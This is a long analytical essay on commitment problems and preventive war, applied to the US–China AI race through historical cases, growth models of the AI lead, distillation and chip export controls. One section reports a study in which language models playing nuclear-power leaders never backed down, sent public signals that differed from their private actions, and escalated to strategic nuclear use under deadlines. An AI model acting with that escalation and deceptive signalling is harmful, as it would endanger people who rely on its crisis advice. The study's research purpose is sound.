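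The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union, while the American monopoly lasted, to stop a bomb programme already well under way, open a closed country to foreign inspectors and give up its veto on atomic matters, where it most needed protection. In return, it would get an American promise to disarm at a later stage. Even if the United States kept that promise, it would still know how to build a bomb and the Soviet Union would not.

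Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order of the American plan, proposing that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had, then work out the controls. The United States would have had to give up its advantage and then trust the Soviet Union to accept inspection. Each government wanted the other to be the first to take a step that was hard to undo, and each had reason to refuse. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never came into force.

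In the model's terms, the Soviet Union was the rising side and could expect a better deal if it waited. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. The American government had expected its monopoly to last longer, so it may also have overestimated how much the Soviets would concede to end it.

The United States did not start a preventive war, though some prominent Americans argued for one. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the United States had a large lead in nuclear technology but could have secured a much smaller lasting advantage by using it. In 1946 it had only a handful of bombs, while the Soviet army was large enough to threaten most of continental Europe. A war would have been enormously destructive and might not have prevented the Soviet bomb for good.

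The failure has other good explanations. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made an unattractive plan look worse, and some historians doubt that either government expected the talks to succeed. American politics also made agreement harder, since Congress passed a law in the summer of 1946 that sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. All these explanations predict a Soviet refusal, as the commitment problem does, so the refusal is not evidence for one over another. The dispute over the order of steps is better evidence for the commitment problem, because it was about what each side could do if the other broke its word.

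### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Quek used the unusually good records of Japanese leaders' deliberations in 1941 to check whether people facing a real shift in power reason as the theory says. He read translated notes from the four imperial conferences that approved the main decisions before the Pacific War, and from the preparatory meetings between cabinet ministers and military chiefs. He left out private remarks and later memoirs because it is easy to pick suggestive quotations after the event.

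The test compares the arguments Japan's leaders made before and after 1 August 1941, when the United States imposed a total oil embargo. Japan depended on imported oil to run its armed forces. At the imperial conference in July, the leaders discussed the war in China, expansion in Asia and a possible attack on the Soviet Union. They knew war with the Americans might follow and wanted to prepare for it, but nobody presented a plan to attack the United States.

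By the conference of 6 September the argument had changed. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, warned that oil and other military supplies were shrinking by the day. Another official expected liquid fuel to run out by the following June or July, and the American navy to keep growing and overtake Japan's after the next autumn. In papers prepared for the meeting, officials considered concessions but rejected them, reasoning that a stronger United States "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". This is nearly the argument that Fearon attributed to Germany in 1914. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it did nothing.

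The shrinking stocks also led leaders to set deadlines. The September conference called for war preparations to be finished by late October, and the November conference fixed the start of the war for early December. The foreign minister complained that this left little room for diplomacy, partly because the Americans would need time for their own procedures. Quek concludes that a fast shift in power can make waiting more damaging for the declining side and also push that side to cut negotiations short. He admits that he cannot tell from the documents whether longer talks would have succeeded.

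The case is strong evidence that leaders use this reasoning, but it is much weaker as an explanation of the war, which Quek does not claim to provide. The United States imposed the embargo, much as it now restricts exports of advanced chips, and did so in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina in July. This shift in power, unlike the one in Powell's model, was open to bargaining, because Washington could have restored the oil. But Washington wanted Japan to leave China first, and Japan's leaders would not give up what they had won there in four years of war. Other historians stress the rivalry between the army and the navy, and the hope that a quick victory would make the Americans settle. Officials who have decided on war may also talk about decline because it makes the decision sound forced.

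With the worked example's illustrative figures, preventive action needed a 35% chance of success to be better than accepting the rival's best credible offer. Nagano claimed only that Japan had "a chance to win a war". If he and his colleagues privately put that chance below about one in three, the commitment problem alone would not explain the attack. A generous American offer might have been enough to prevent it, but Japan never received one. The United States was growing stronger and was also demanding large, immediate concessions.

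### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In an experiment reported in February 2026 in *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included tests of an alliance, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. Among other things, Payne asked whether the models would behave as theories of rising and declining powers predict.

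On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

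No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models but won 75% of those with a time limit, in which it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline.

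The deadline result is only loosely comparable to Japan's shrinking oil stocks. The 21 games are spread over seven scenarios, leaving only a few games for each, and the scenarios differ in several ways at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of a shift in power the way Quek and Tingley did. Every game ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, which makes them a poor test of whether two sides would settle. The models have also learned from enormous amounts of text, probably including many accounts of crises and much of the theory under test, so a model that writes like a worried strategist may be imitating one.

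Some direct evidence suggests that language models are poor stand-ins for officials. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. Payne says that such simulations are useful only when researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. His games are better evidence of what advice a government might get from one of these models in a crisis than of what the government would do.

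## Whether an AI lead shrinks or grows

A developer with the best AI systems can use them to build better ones, and this feedback may make its lead grow by itself. Diffusion shrinks the lead, because trailing developers can copy, buy or steal much of what the leader has worked out, usually for less than it cost to discover. Whether the United States or China is the declining side depends on which effect is stronger.

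### A model of the gap

Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's. Suppose that each improves in proportion to what it already has, at a rate b that measures the strength of feedback. The follower also learns from the leader, at a rate c times the distance between them:

dL/dt = bL

dF/dt = bF + c(L − F)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the change in the gap, G = L − F:

dG/dt = (b − c)G

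The gap compounds when the feedback rate, b, is higher than the diffusion rate, c, and shrinks when it is lower. If b is 0.5 a year and c is 1.5, the gap halves in about 0.7 years. If b rises to 2 and c stays at 1.5, the gap doubles in about 1.4 years. These rates are illustrative, like the figures in the worked example.

At b = 0.5, the leader's capability doubles about every 17 months, and at b = 2 about every four months. At c = 1.5, the follower would close half the gap in five and a half months if the leader stood still. The gap grows if the leader's doubling time is shorter than the time the follower would need to halve the gap with a stationary leader. Whether the lead grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size, which is why *Demonstrating Restraint* treats even a small American lead as one that could compound into a much larger one.

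Fast progress isn't enough to show that b is high. A leader may be improving quickly without any feedback, because investors give it more money every year. The gap then settles at the size where the follower's learning offsets the leader's extra spending, rather than compounding. Evidence for feedback has to show that AI systems themselves are speeding up research.

### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put China between four and nine months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might widen to nine months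 under export controls and a crackdown on copying.

Other estimates measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the world's best models. The best open models are now Chinese, so their lag is a rough guide to China's. In May 2026, Epoch AI took the strongest open model available on each day since January and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to outscore the older model rather than come within the margin of error.

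The longer figure seems more accurate. Over the same months, open models trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Eight points is also roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

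The best evidence that the gap has been shrinking comes from tests of hacking ability. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. But the gap may have stopped shrinking. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so comparing their figures can't settle whether the gap is still shrinking.

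Some people think China has already caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made that case in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, the part of a website or app that users see. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index found a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models.

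Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models managed to run code of their choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying from American models may explain why Chinese progress is so uneven. China could be level with the United States at building websites and still be well behind at hacking, which worries governments far more.

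Public tests also tend to understate how far the follower lags, because developers can tune a model to them. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models. CAISI, which included tests that developers could not have seen, put it eight months behind. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5's 96% on a public mathematics contest but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another. *How far behind are open models* compares a wider set of benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host open models for private tests and sometimes run them badly.

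Release dates also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. A Chinese official reading the benchmarks therefore sees a smaller lead than the American labs actually have.

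### How the follower keeps up

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, according to an Institute for Progress figure cited by ChinaTalk. The institute estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lag is about half that, so something other than computing power is narrowing the lead.

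Separate work gives a similar answer for the effect of computing power. Matching an existing level of AI capability gets cheaper every year. The discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes estimates that the cost falls 16- to 26-fold annually. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would match it ten months to a year later. One commenter thinks these estimates are too high, partly because newer models are better tuned to the tests. If the commenter is right, the lag from computing power alone would be longer than a year, and Chinese companies would be making up even more of that lag in other ways.

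In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho writes that a laboratory short of computing power can try to find better methods faster than its richer rivals, copy the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models directly. Ho sees little reason to expect the first approach to work, and ChinaTalk adds that richer laboratories can run more experiments. One way to use the leader's models is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the US Senate as prompting one model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported large-scale attempts to do this. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic accused Alibaba in September of a campaign involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

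The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and the estimate relies on a few cases such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model, so it could easily be wrong by several months. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain somewhat more than that in total. The datasets and practice tasks that leading laboratories pay a premium for often sell for much less a few months later. Researchers publish methods and gossip about unpublished ones, and spies can steal secrets or whole models.

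All of these channels raise c, and American companies can close some of them. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk mentions one workaround, resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and in some cases sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect a model's coding work, because the customer sees the code and every action the model took, and can test the results.

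Companies could also lower c by releasing their models later. If copying is worth six months of progress to China, an extra six-month delay would deprive it of about six months of new models to copy. ChinaTalk argues that the balance between the best models might hardly change. Feedback inside the American laboratories would continue during the delay, so the true gap could grow while the public gap stayed the same.

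In the model, diffusion (c) can close the gap but never put the follower ahead, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. A China that only copied therefore could not count on a rise like the one in the worked example. It would also have to improve faster than the United States independently, or make better use of the same AI models, as some Chinese strategists reportedly expect to do with robots and drones.

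### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Most claims that feedback is already strong come from people who build or regulate AI and have something at stake. In his September essay, Amodei described AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. Anthropic's earlier essay on 2028 said that developers were increasingly using AI to help train new models, and used this to argue for quick action on export controls and distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns of an approaching threshold at which AI-assisted engineering could speed up AI development. It also notes that MiniMax, a Chinese company, says M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training. If that is true, feedback is not limited to American companies, and a follower that copied a good programming model would also copy some of the leader's feedback.

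Epoch's index provides an outside check. Its top score has risen faster since September 2024 than it did before, but the faster rise began with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies produced these models by changing how they trained them, which didn't require AI to do the research. The top score has since risen in a straight line. If a point on the index stands for the same proportional improvement at any level, b has been roughly constant for two years. A strengthening loop should bend the line upwards. The check is imperfect because the index covers mostly public models, and the first effects would appear inside companies.

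Heavy use of AI can also speed up research less than expected. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only a third faster. Automating half the work would at most double the pace. Experiments take chips and time even when AI designs them, and each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. For the feedback loop between AI and AI research to sustain itself, each generation of models would have to speed up research enough to overcome the greater difficulty of the next step.

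If that happened, computing power would matter even more, because a laboratory with 16 times as many chips could run many more AI researchers and experiments. The Chinese laboratories also have less money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of the six leading ones at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's. So the simple model's assumption that both sides have the same b is probably wrong.

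### Why a steady lag can be a growing gap

The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a four-month lag represents. A follower four months behind faces a leader with about 1.5 times its capability if capability doubles every seven months, and twice its capability if it doubles every four. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

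The simple model has the opposite problem. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5, with b = 2 and c = 1.5, the gap doubles to 1 after 1.4 years, but by then the leader is at 16 and the follower at 15. The follower's lag has shrunk from four months to less than two weeks. Nothing like this has happened between the United States and China in three years of measurement.

A different feedback rate for each side fits the record better. Let the follower's own rate be a, lower than the leader's b. The follower's capability, as a share of the leader's, then settles at

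F/L = c / (c + b − a)

With b = 2, a = 1 and c = 1.5, the follower settles at 60% of the leader's level, about three months behind. If feedback in the leading country becomes much stronger and b rises to 4, the follower drops to a third of the leader's level, but its lag grows only from 3.1 months to 3.3. Someone tracking only the lag in months would see almost no change, even though the leader's capability had risen from 1.7 times the follower's to three times.

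Capability scores provide some information that a lead measured in months does not. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. That is a large difference for eight months, though the scores don't measure how much military or economic power it provides.

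Bargainers also need to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Most published lags, including nearly all the estimates above, are backward-looking. The forward-looking gap depends on future chips, talent and access to the leader's models. It would be much longer than seven months if the United States stopped the copying, and ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had to do without American advances.

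### The lead of a company, a country and a coalition

Leads between American companies are short. In Epoch AI's table, Google took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it two weeks later by a margin well within the uncertainty of the scores. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but not in software engineering. A strong enough feedback loop could leave one company permanently ahead.

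A country's lead is steadier than a single company's because it depends on whichever of the country's companies is best at the time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese companies that take turns at the top. Having so many companies makes China's position hard to attack one company at a time, and it lets American knowledge spread to more places. But it also divides a small stock of chips among many users, which makes it harder for any one of them to start a feedback loop.

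A company's lead is not automatically its government's, since Washington would have to buy, borrow or seize the systems before it could use them against anyone. Rivals may not make that distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The analysts regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. That belief may matter as much to the bargaining problem as the government's actual access to the systems.

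Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would gain from both measures, and its figure assumes that they work. But if feedback takes hold in a few American laboratories, Britain, Japan or France could belong to a coalition that is pulling away from China while they themselves lose ground to the United States. They would then have their own reasons to want promises from the United States about how it will use its power.

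The United States is the declining side if diffusion shrinks its lead, and China is if feedback widens it. The measurements so far fit neither case well, because China's lag and the pace of the frontier have both been fairly steady, so the two countries' relative positions have changed little. If feedback strengthened, China could become the declining side well before the published lag showed it, and the American laboratories would probably know first.

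## How large, how fast and how visible an AI power shift would be

Under Powell's condition, a side that expects to decline gains by acting early only if its rival will soon be able to take much more by force than it can today. A large lead in AI may not give a state that much power over a rival with nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied much of the theory of commitment problems, argues that AI is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He makes this argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, but Fearon applies the term, and his argument, to everything from today's models to superintelligence.

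Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet its weapons make it dangerous for any of them to invade. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to deter invasion in the same way if AI makes one country vastly richer than another. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker.

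To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and since nobody could rehearse the whole operation, even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose between plans at random. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the state's cities in advance.

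By contrast, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on a personal blog, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to track submarines and mobile launchers, aim missiles more precisely and shoot down enough of the surviving missiles for an imperfect strike to suffice. This depends on AI making large structures in space much cheaper. The argument is more specific than most claims about a decisive strategic advantage, but it also shows how much hardware such an advantage would need. A rival could see the satellites being launched and start building decoys.

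Fearon's argument is more persuasive about survival than about lesser stakes. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A bargain between the United States and China would also cover trade and influence. Neither government could credibly threaten nuclear war over every issue in the bargain, so power over these lesser stakes could still shift a long way.

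### When victory costs the winner nothing

Some writers who expect a decisive strategic advantage also assume that the winner could use it without suffering any retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this into a model of a race to AGI. For comparison, the paper first describes a nuclear standoff in which a first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

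V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where D is the damage from retaliation and I is a cost the attacker pays in any case. If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth more than all the damage that retaliation would do. In the AGI race, the paper assumes that the winner dominates the loser absolutely and that the loser cannot strike back. Its conclusion that deterrence fails follows largely from that assumption.

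The same assumption matters a lot in Powell's model, where the winner shares later benefits only because fighting for them would be costly. In the worked example, whose figures are illustrative, if the rising side were certain to win at no cost, its lock-in payoff next period would be 10, the whole flow. The most it could credibly offer today would fall from 2.8 to 1, this period's benefits alone.

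Preventive action, which is worth 8 to the rival if it succeeds, is therefore worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 0.125, rather than 0.35. A sabotage campaign with a one-in-four chance is now worth trying. The destruction a war would cause is also no longer enough to deter the rival. With a 0.7 chance of winning today, it would do better to fight even if the war destroyed 85% of the stakes, because 0.7 × 0.15 × 10 is 1.05, slightly more than the offer.

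If Fearon is right, fighting stays destructive even for the eventual winner. Suppose the rising side is certain to win a conflict next period, but that conflict would be as destructive as one today. The two sides can still reach a deal if conflict destroys more than 37.5% of the stakes, which a nuclear exchange could easily do. The loser's ability to retaliate therefore matters more to the bargain than how capable the winner's AI becomes.

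A dominant state might share for reasons that the model leaves out, such as the value of trade or the moral concerns of its voters. But the rival would have to rely on those reasons after losing any means of forcing the dominant state to share.

### How long a period lasts

In Powell's model, a period is the time during which neither side can renegotiate or respond, so the terms stay fixed. If power shifts over two years and the governments need three to agree on new terms, the shift counts as a single jump.

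Even if governments meet often enough that power shifts only a little between meetings, their bargain may still break down. The game theorist Colin Krainin extended Powell's model to shifts that continue over many periods and found that a series of small shifts can break a bargain even when none of them would do so alone. The declining side looks ahead to where the series leads and may prefer to act before the shifts begin.

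Suppose the rising side's chance of winning in the worked example climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 in three equal steps. No single step meets Powell's condition, because the largest shift is 0.96 and the surplus from peace is 2. To keep the peace, the rising side can offer its rival at most everything during the climb and 3.6 once it reaches full strength. The declining side compares the total with the 5.6 it can lock in now.

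| Periods the rise takes | Benefits handed over during the rise | Credible share afterwards, valued today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.92 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 2.36 | 5.80 |

The bargain fails if the rise takes three periods. If it takes four, the bargain becomes possible, but the rising side would have to give up nearly everything in all four.

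More frequent meetings do not change this result, because a shorter period also brings fewer benefits to hand over. If a period in the example is a year, a deal is possible only if the rise takes more than about three and a half years, even if the two governments meet every week. If they value next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's instead of 0.9, the rise has to take more than seven years.

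AI capabilities are improving much faster than that. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute has made a similar estimate. The first round of strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted two and a half years, enough time for seven doublings at this rate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, points out in his chapter of the same volume that past agreements with serious verification took years to research, negotiate and carry out. Governments can move faster when the objects are easy to identify and count. The Washington naval conference, which dealt with battleships, produced its treaty in under three months.

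A four-month doubling time measures progress in the best models, not how fast power shifts between states. The United States and China have been improving at broadly similar rates, and even if one pulled away, it would need time to turn better models into military strength. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who may disagree. Hacking is the main exception, because a state can use a better hacking system without building anything first. A lead in hacking could change the balance of power long before a lead in robots or missile defence did.

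Brundage thinks the whole strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as it regularly does among AI companies. That comparison is weak, since one company can overtake another without changing what their government could win in a war. But a government may still make decisions based on how fast it thinks power is shifting. If officials in Beijing believed that a new American system would become decisive within six months, they would have to decide before then whether to act, even if they were wrong.

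### Hidden projects and training runs

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack deters a state from arming if its rivals can see everything it does. If they can't, they may attack because they suspect it is arming. Both results depend on the gain in power being large compared with the losses from a war, because a rival would tolerate a smaller build-up.

When arming would bring a state a large gain in power that its rival could easily miss, in equilibrium the state sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence of arming. If the state never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack without evidence, so the state would be tempted to arm in secret. If it always armed, the rival would always attack, and arming would be pointless. Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 without finding an active nuclear weapons programme.

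Foreign governments can see only part of a large AI training run. Brundage explains that advanced chips come from a few companies, and that big data centres are conspicuous to build and use a lot of electricity. But outsiders cannot tell what the chips inside are doing, a country can rent computing power abroad, and satellites cannot detect a better training method.

The worked example roughly shows how much suspicion is dangerous, since a 62% chance of a jump to 0.8 was enough to break the deal. Suppose China thinks there is a 70% chance that the United States has a secret project that would produce such a jump. If inspectors have an even chance of finding the project if it exists, and they find nothing, China should lower its estimate to about 54%, which makes a bargain possible again. Inspections can therefore help even if they miss half of all violations, as long as suspicion is not too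 high to begin with.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. One reason is that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. That may make governments hesitate, but it also means that a state being watched cannot prove it hasn't crossed one. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a secret cyberattack could weaken one side without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

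AI also differs from the build-up that Debs and Monteiro describe, because companies train large models to sell them. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that fears an attack can avoid one by visibly not arming. The United States could hardly do the same without closing much of its technology industry. A Chinese official who sees a huge new data centre learns little about American military plans, and the threat of attack may not stop the company building it.

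### The case for a fast, open race

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears alongside Fearon's and Brundage's, thinks the greatest danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. When governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do, they may assume the worst and feel pressure to strike early. She cites the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. A faster race would shorten this period if governments could follow its progress through published tests, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. Kreps also hopes that AGI would help leaders forecast how a rival might interpret a sanction or blockade.

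Brundage sees speed as dangerous in itself. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after decades of diplomacy, military dialogue and work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and a fast AI race would leave no time for anything similar. Competition also encourages companies to cut corners. Some once held new models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

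They also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he was even roughly right, a faster race could shorten the period of uncertainty only a little.

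Like the incident channel, openness can clear up misunderstandings without making promises more credible, and the declining side may learn from it exactly when to act. A faster race would not upset the balance if both sides advanced together, but if one pulled ahead, it would leave less time to compensate the other. Kreps's case for openness is therefore stronger than her case for speed. She concedes that even openness is hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may end up at a disadvantage.

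### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which a state might attack over AGI. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought an attack more likely if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent one. A later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions.

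Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND version at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). By his account, its framework has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond to numbers in the worked example. The fourth affects how much leaders expect to gain from peace. A government that expects its rival to attack or make extreme demands later will accept more risk to stop it now.

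The worked example suggests that a state with a monopoly might be the more likely attacker, because using its own AGI should improve its chances and limit its losses, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger opponent. This is awkward for a lead-based regime, because the country offering the rules could also have the best opportunity to use force. A rival that was catching up would want protection against attack by the leader before it agreed to anything else.

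The RAND version also recommends making attacks less likely to succeed, for example by spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying on winning the race for its security. In the worked example, reducing the chance of successful sabotage from 40% to 30% deters sabotage by a rival that expects its defeat to involve losses, but not by one that expects the winner to take everything without loss. Dispersing and fortifying data centres would also make them harder for inspectors to count.

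In the RAND version, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence from the claim that China would then act to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for dominance with sabotage. Fearon guesses that few leaders would plan a nuclear first strike because of better odds, but that each side's fear of the other could still cause a war during a crisis.

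Clark sees a dilemma in the finding about beliefs, because explaining powerful AI to leaders may make them more willing to attack. A state that wants to found a regime faces the same problem if it tries to persuade its rival to sign by describing how overwhelming its AI will be. In the worked example, a rival with a 20% chance of successful sabotage values that option at 1.6. If it expected the leader to suffer some losses in winning, it would accept the leader's best credible offer, which is worth 2.8. If the leader convinced it that victory would involve no losses, the best credible offer would be worth only 1, and the rival would do better to choose sabotage.

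## Chip export controls and the rival's willingness to bargain

Export controls on chips are the main tool the United States uses to influence how fast power shifts in AI. Companies need many thousands of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips Chinese companies may buy. In Powell's model neither side can change the speed of the shift, but a leader can use export controls to try to change it.

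### One measure, two opposite effects

If the rival is catching up, controls make a bargain easier. In the worked example, with illustrative figures, the rival's chance of winning a conflict rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If controls hold it to 0.6, the rival can lock in only 4.8 next period instead of 6.4. It can then credibly offer the leader 5.68, slightly more than the 5.6 the leader could lock in by acting now. Controls can also help if they only delay the rise, because a bargain that fails when the rise takes three periods becomes possible when it takes four.

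If the leader is the side gaining power, the same controls can destroy a bargain. Suppose the leader's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 without controls and to 0.8 with them. Without controls, the leader can credibly offer the rival 5.68, and the rival accepts. With controls, the best credible offer falls to 4.24, and the rival does better by acting first. Controls raise the leader's chance of winning by 0.2 in both cases, but here they deepen the loss the rival expects. A rival too weak to use force can instead build its own chips so that the leader can no longer restrict them.

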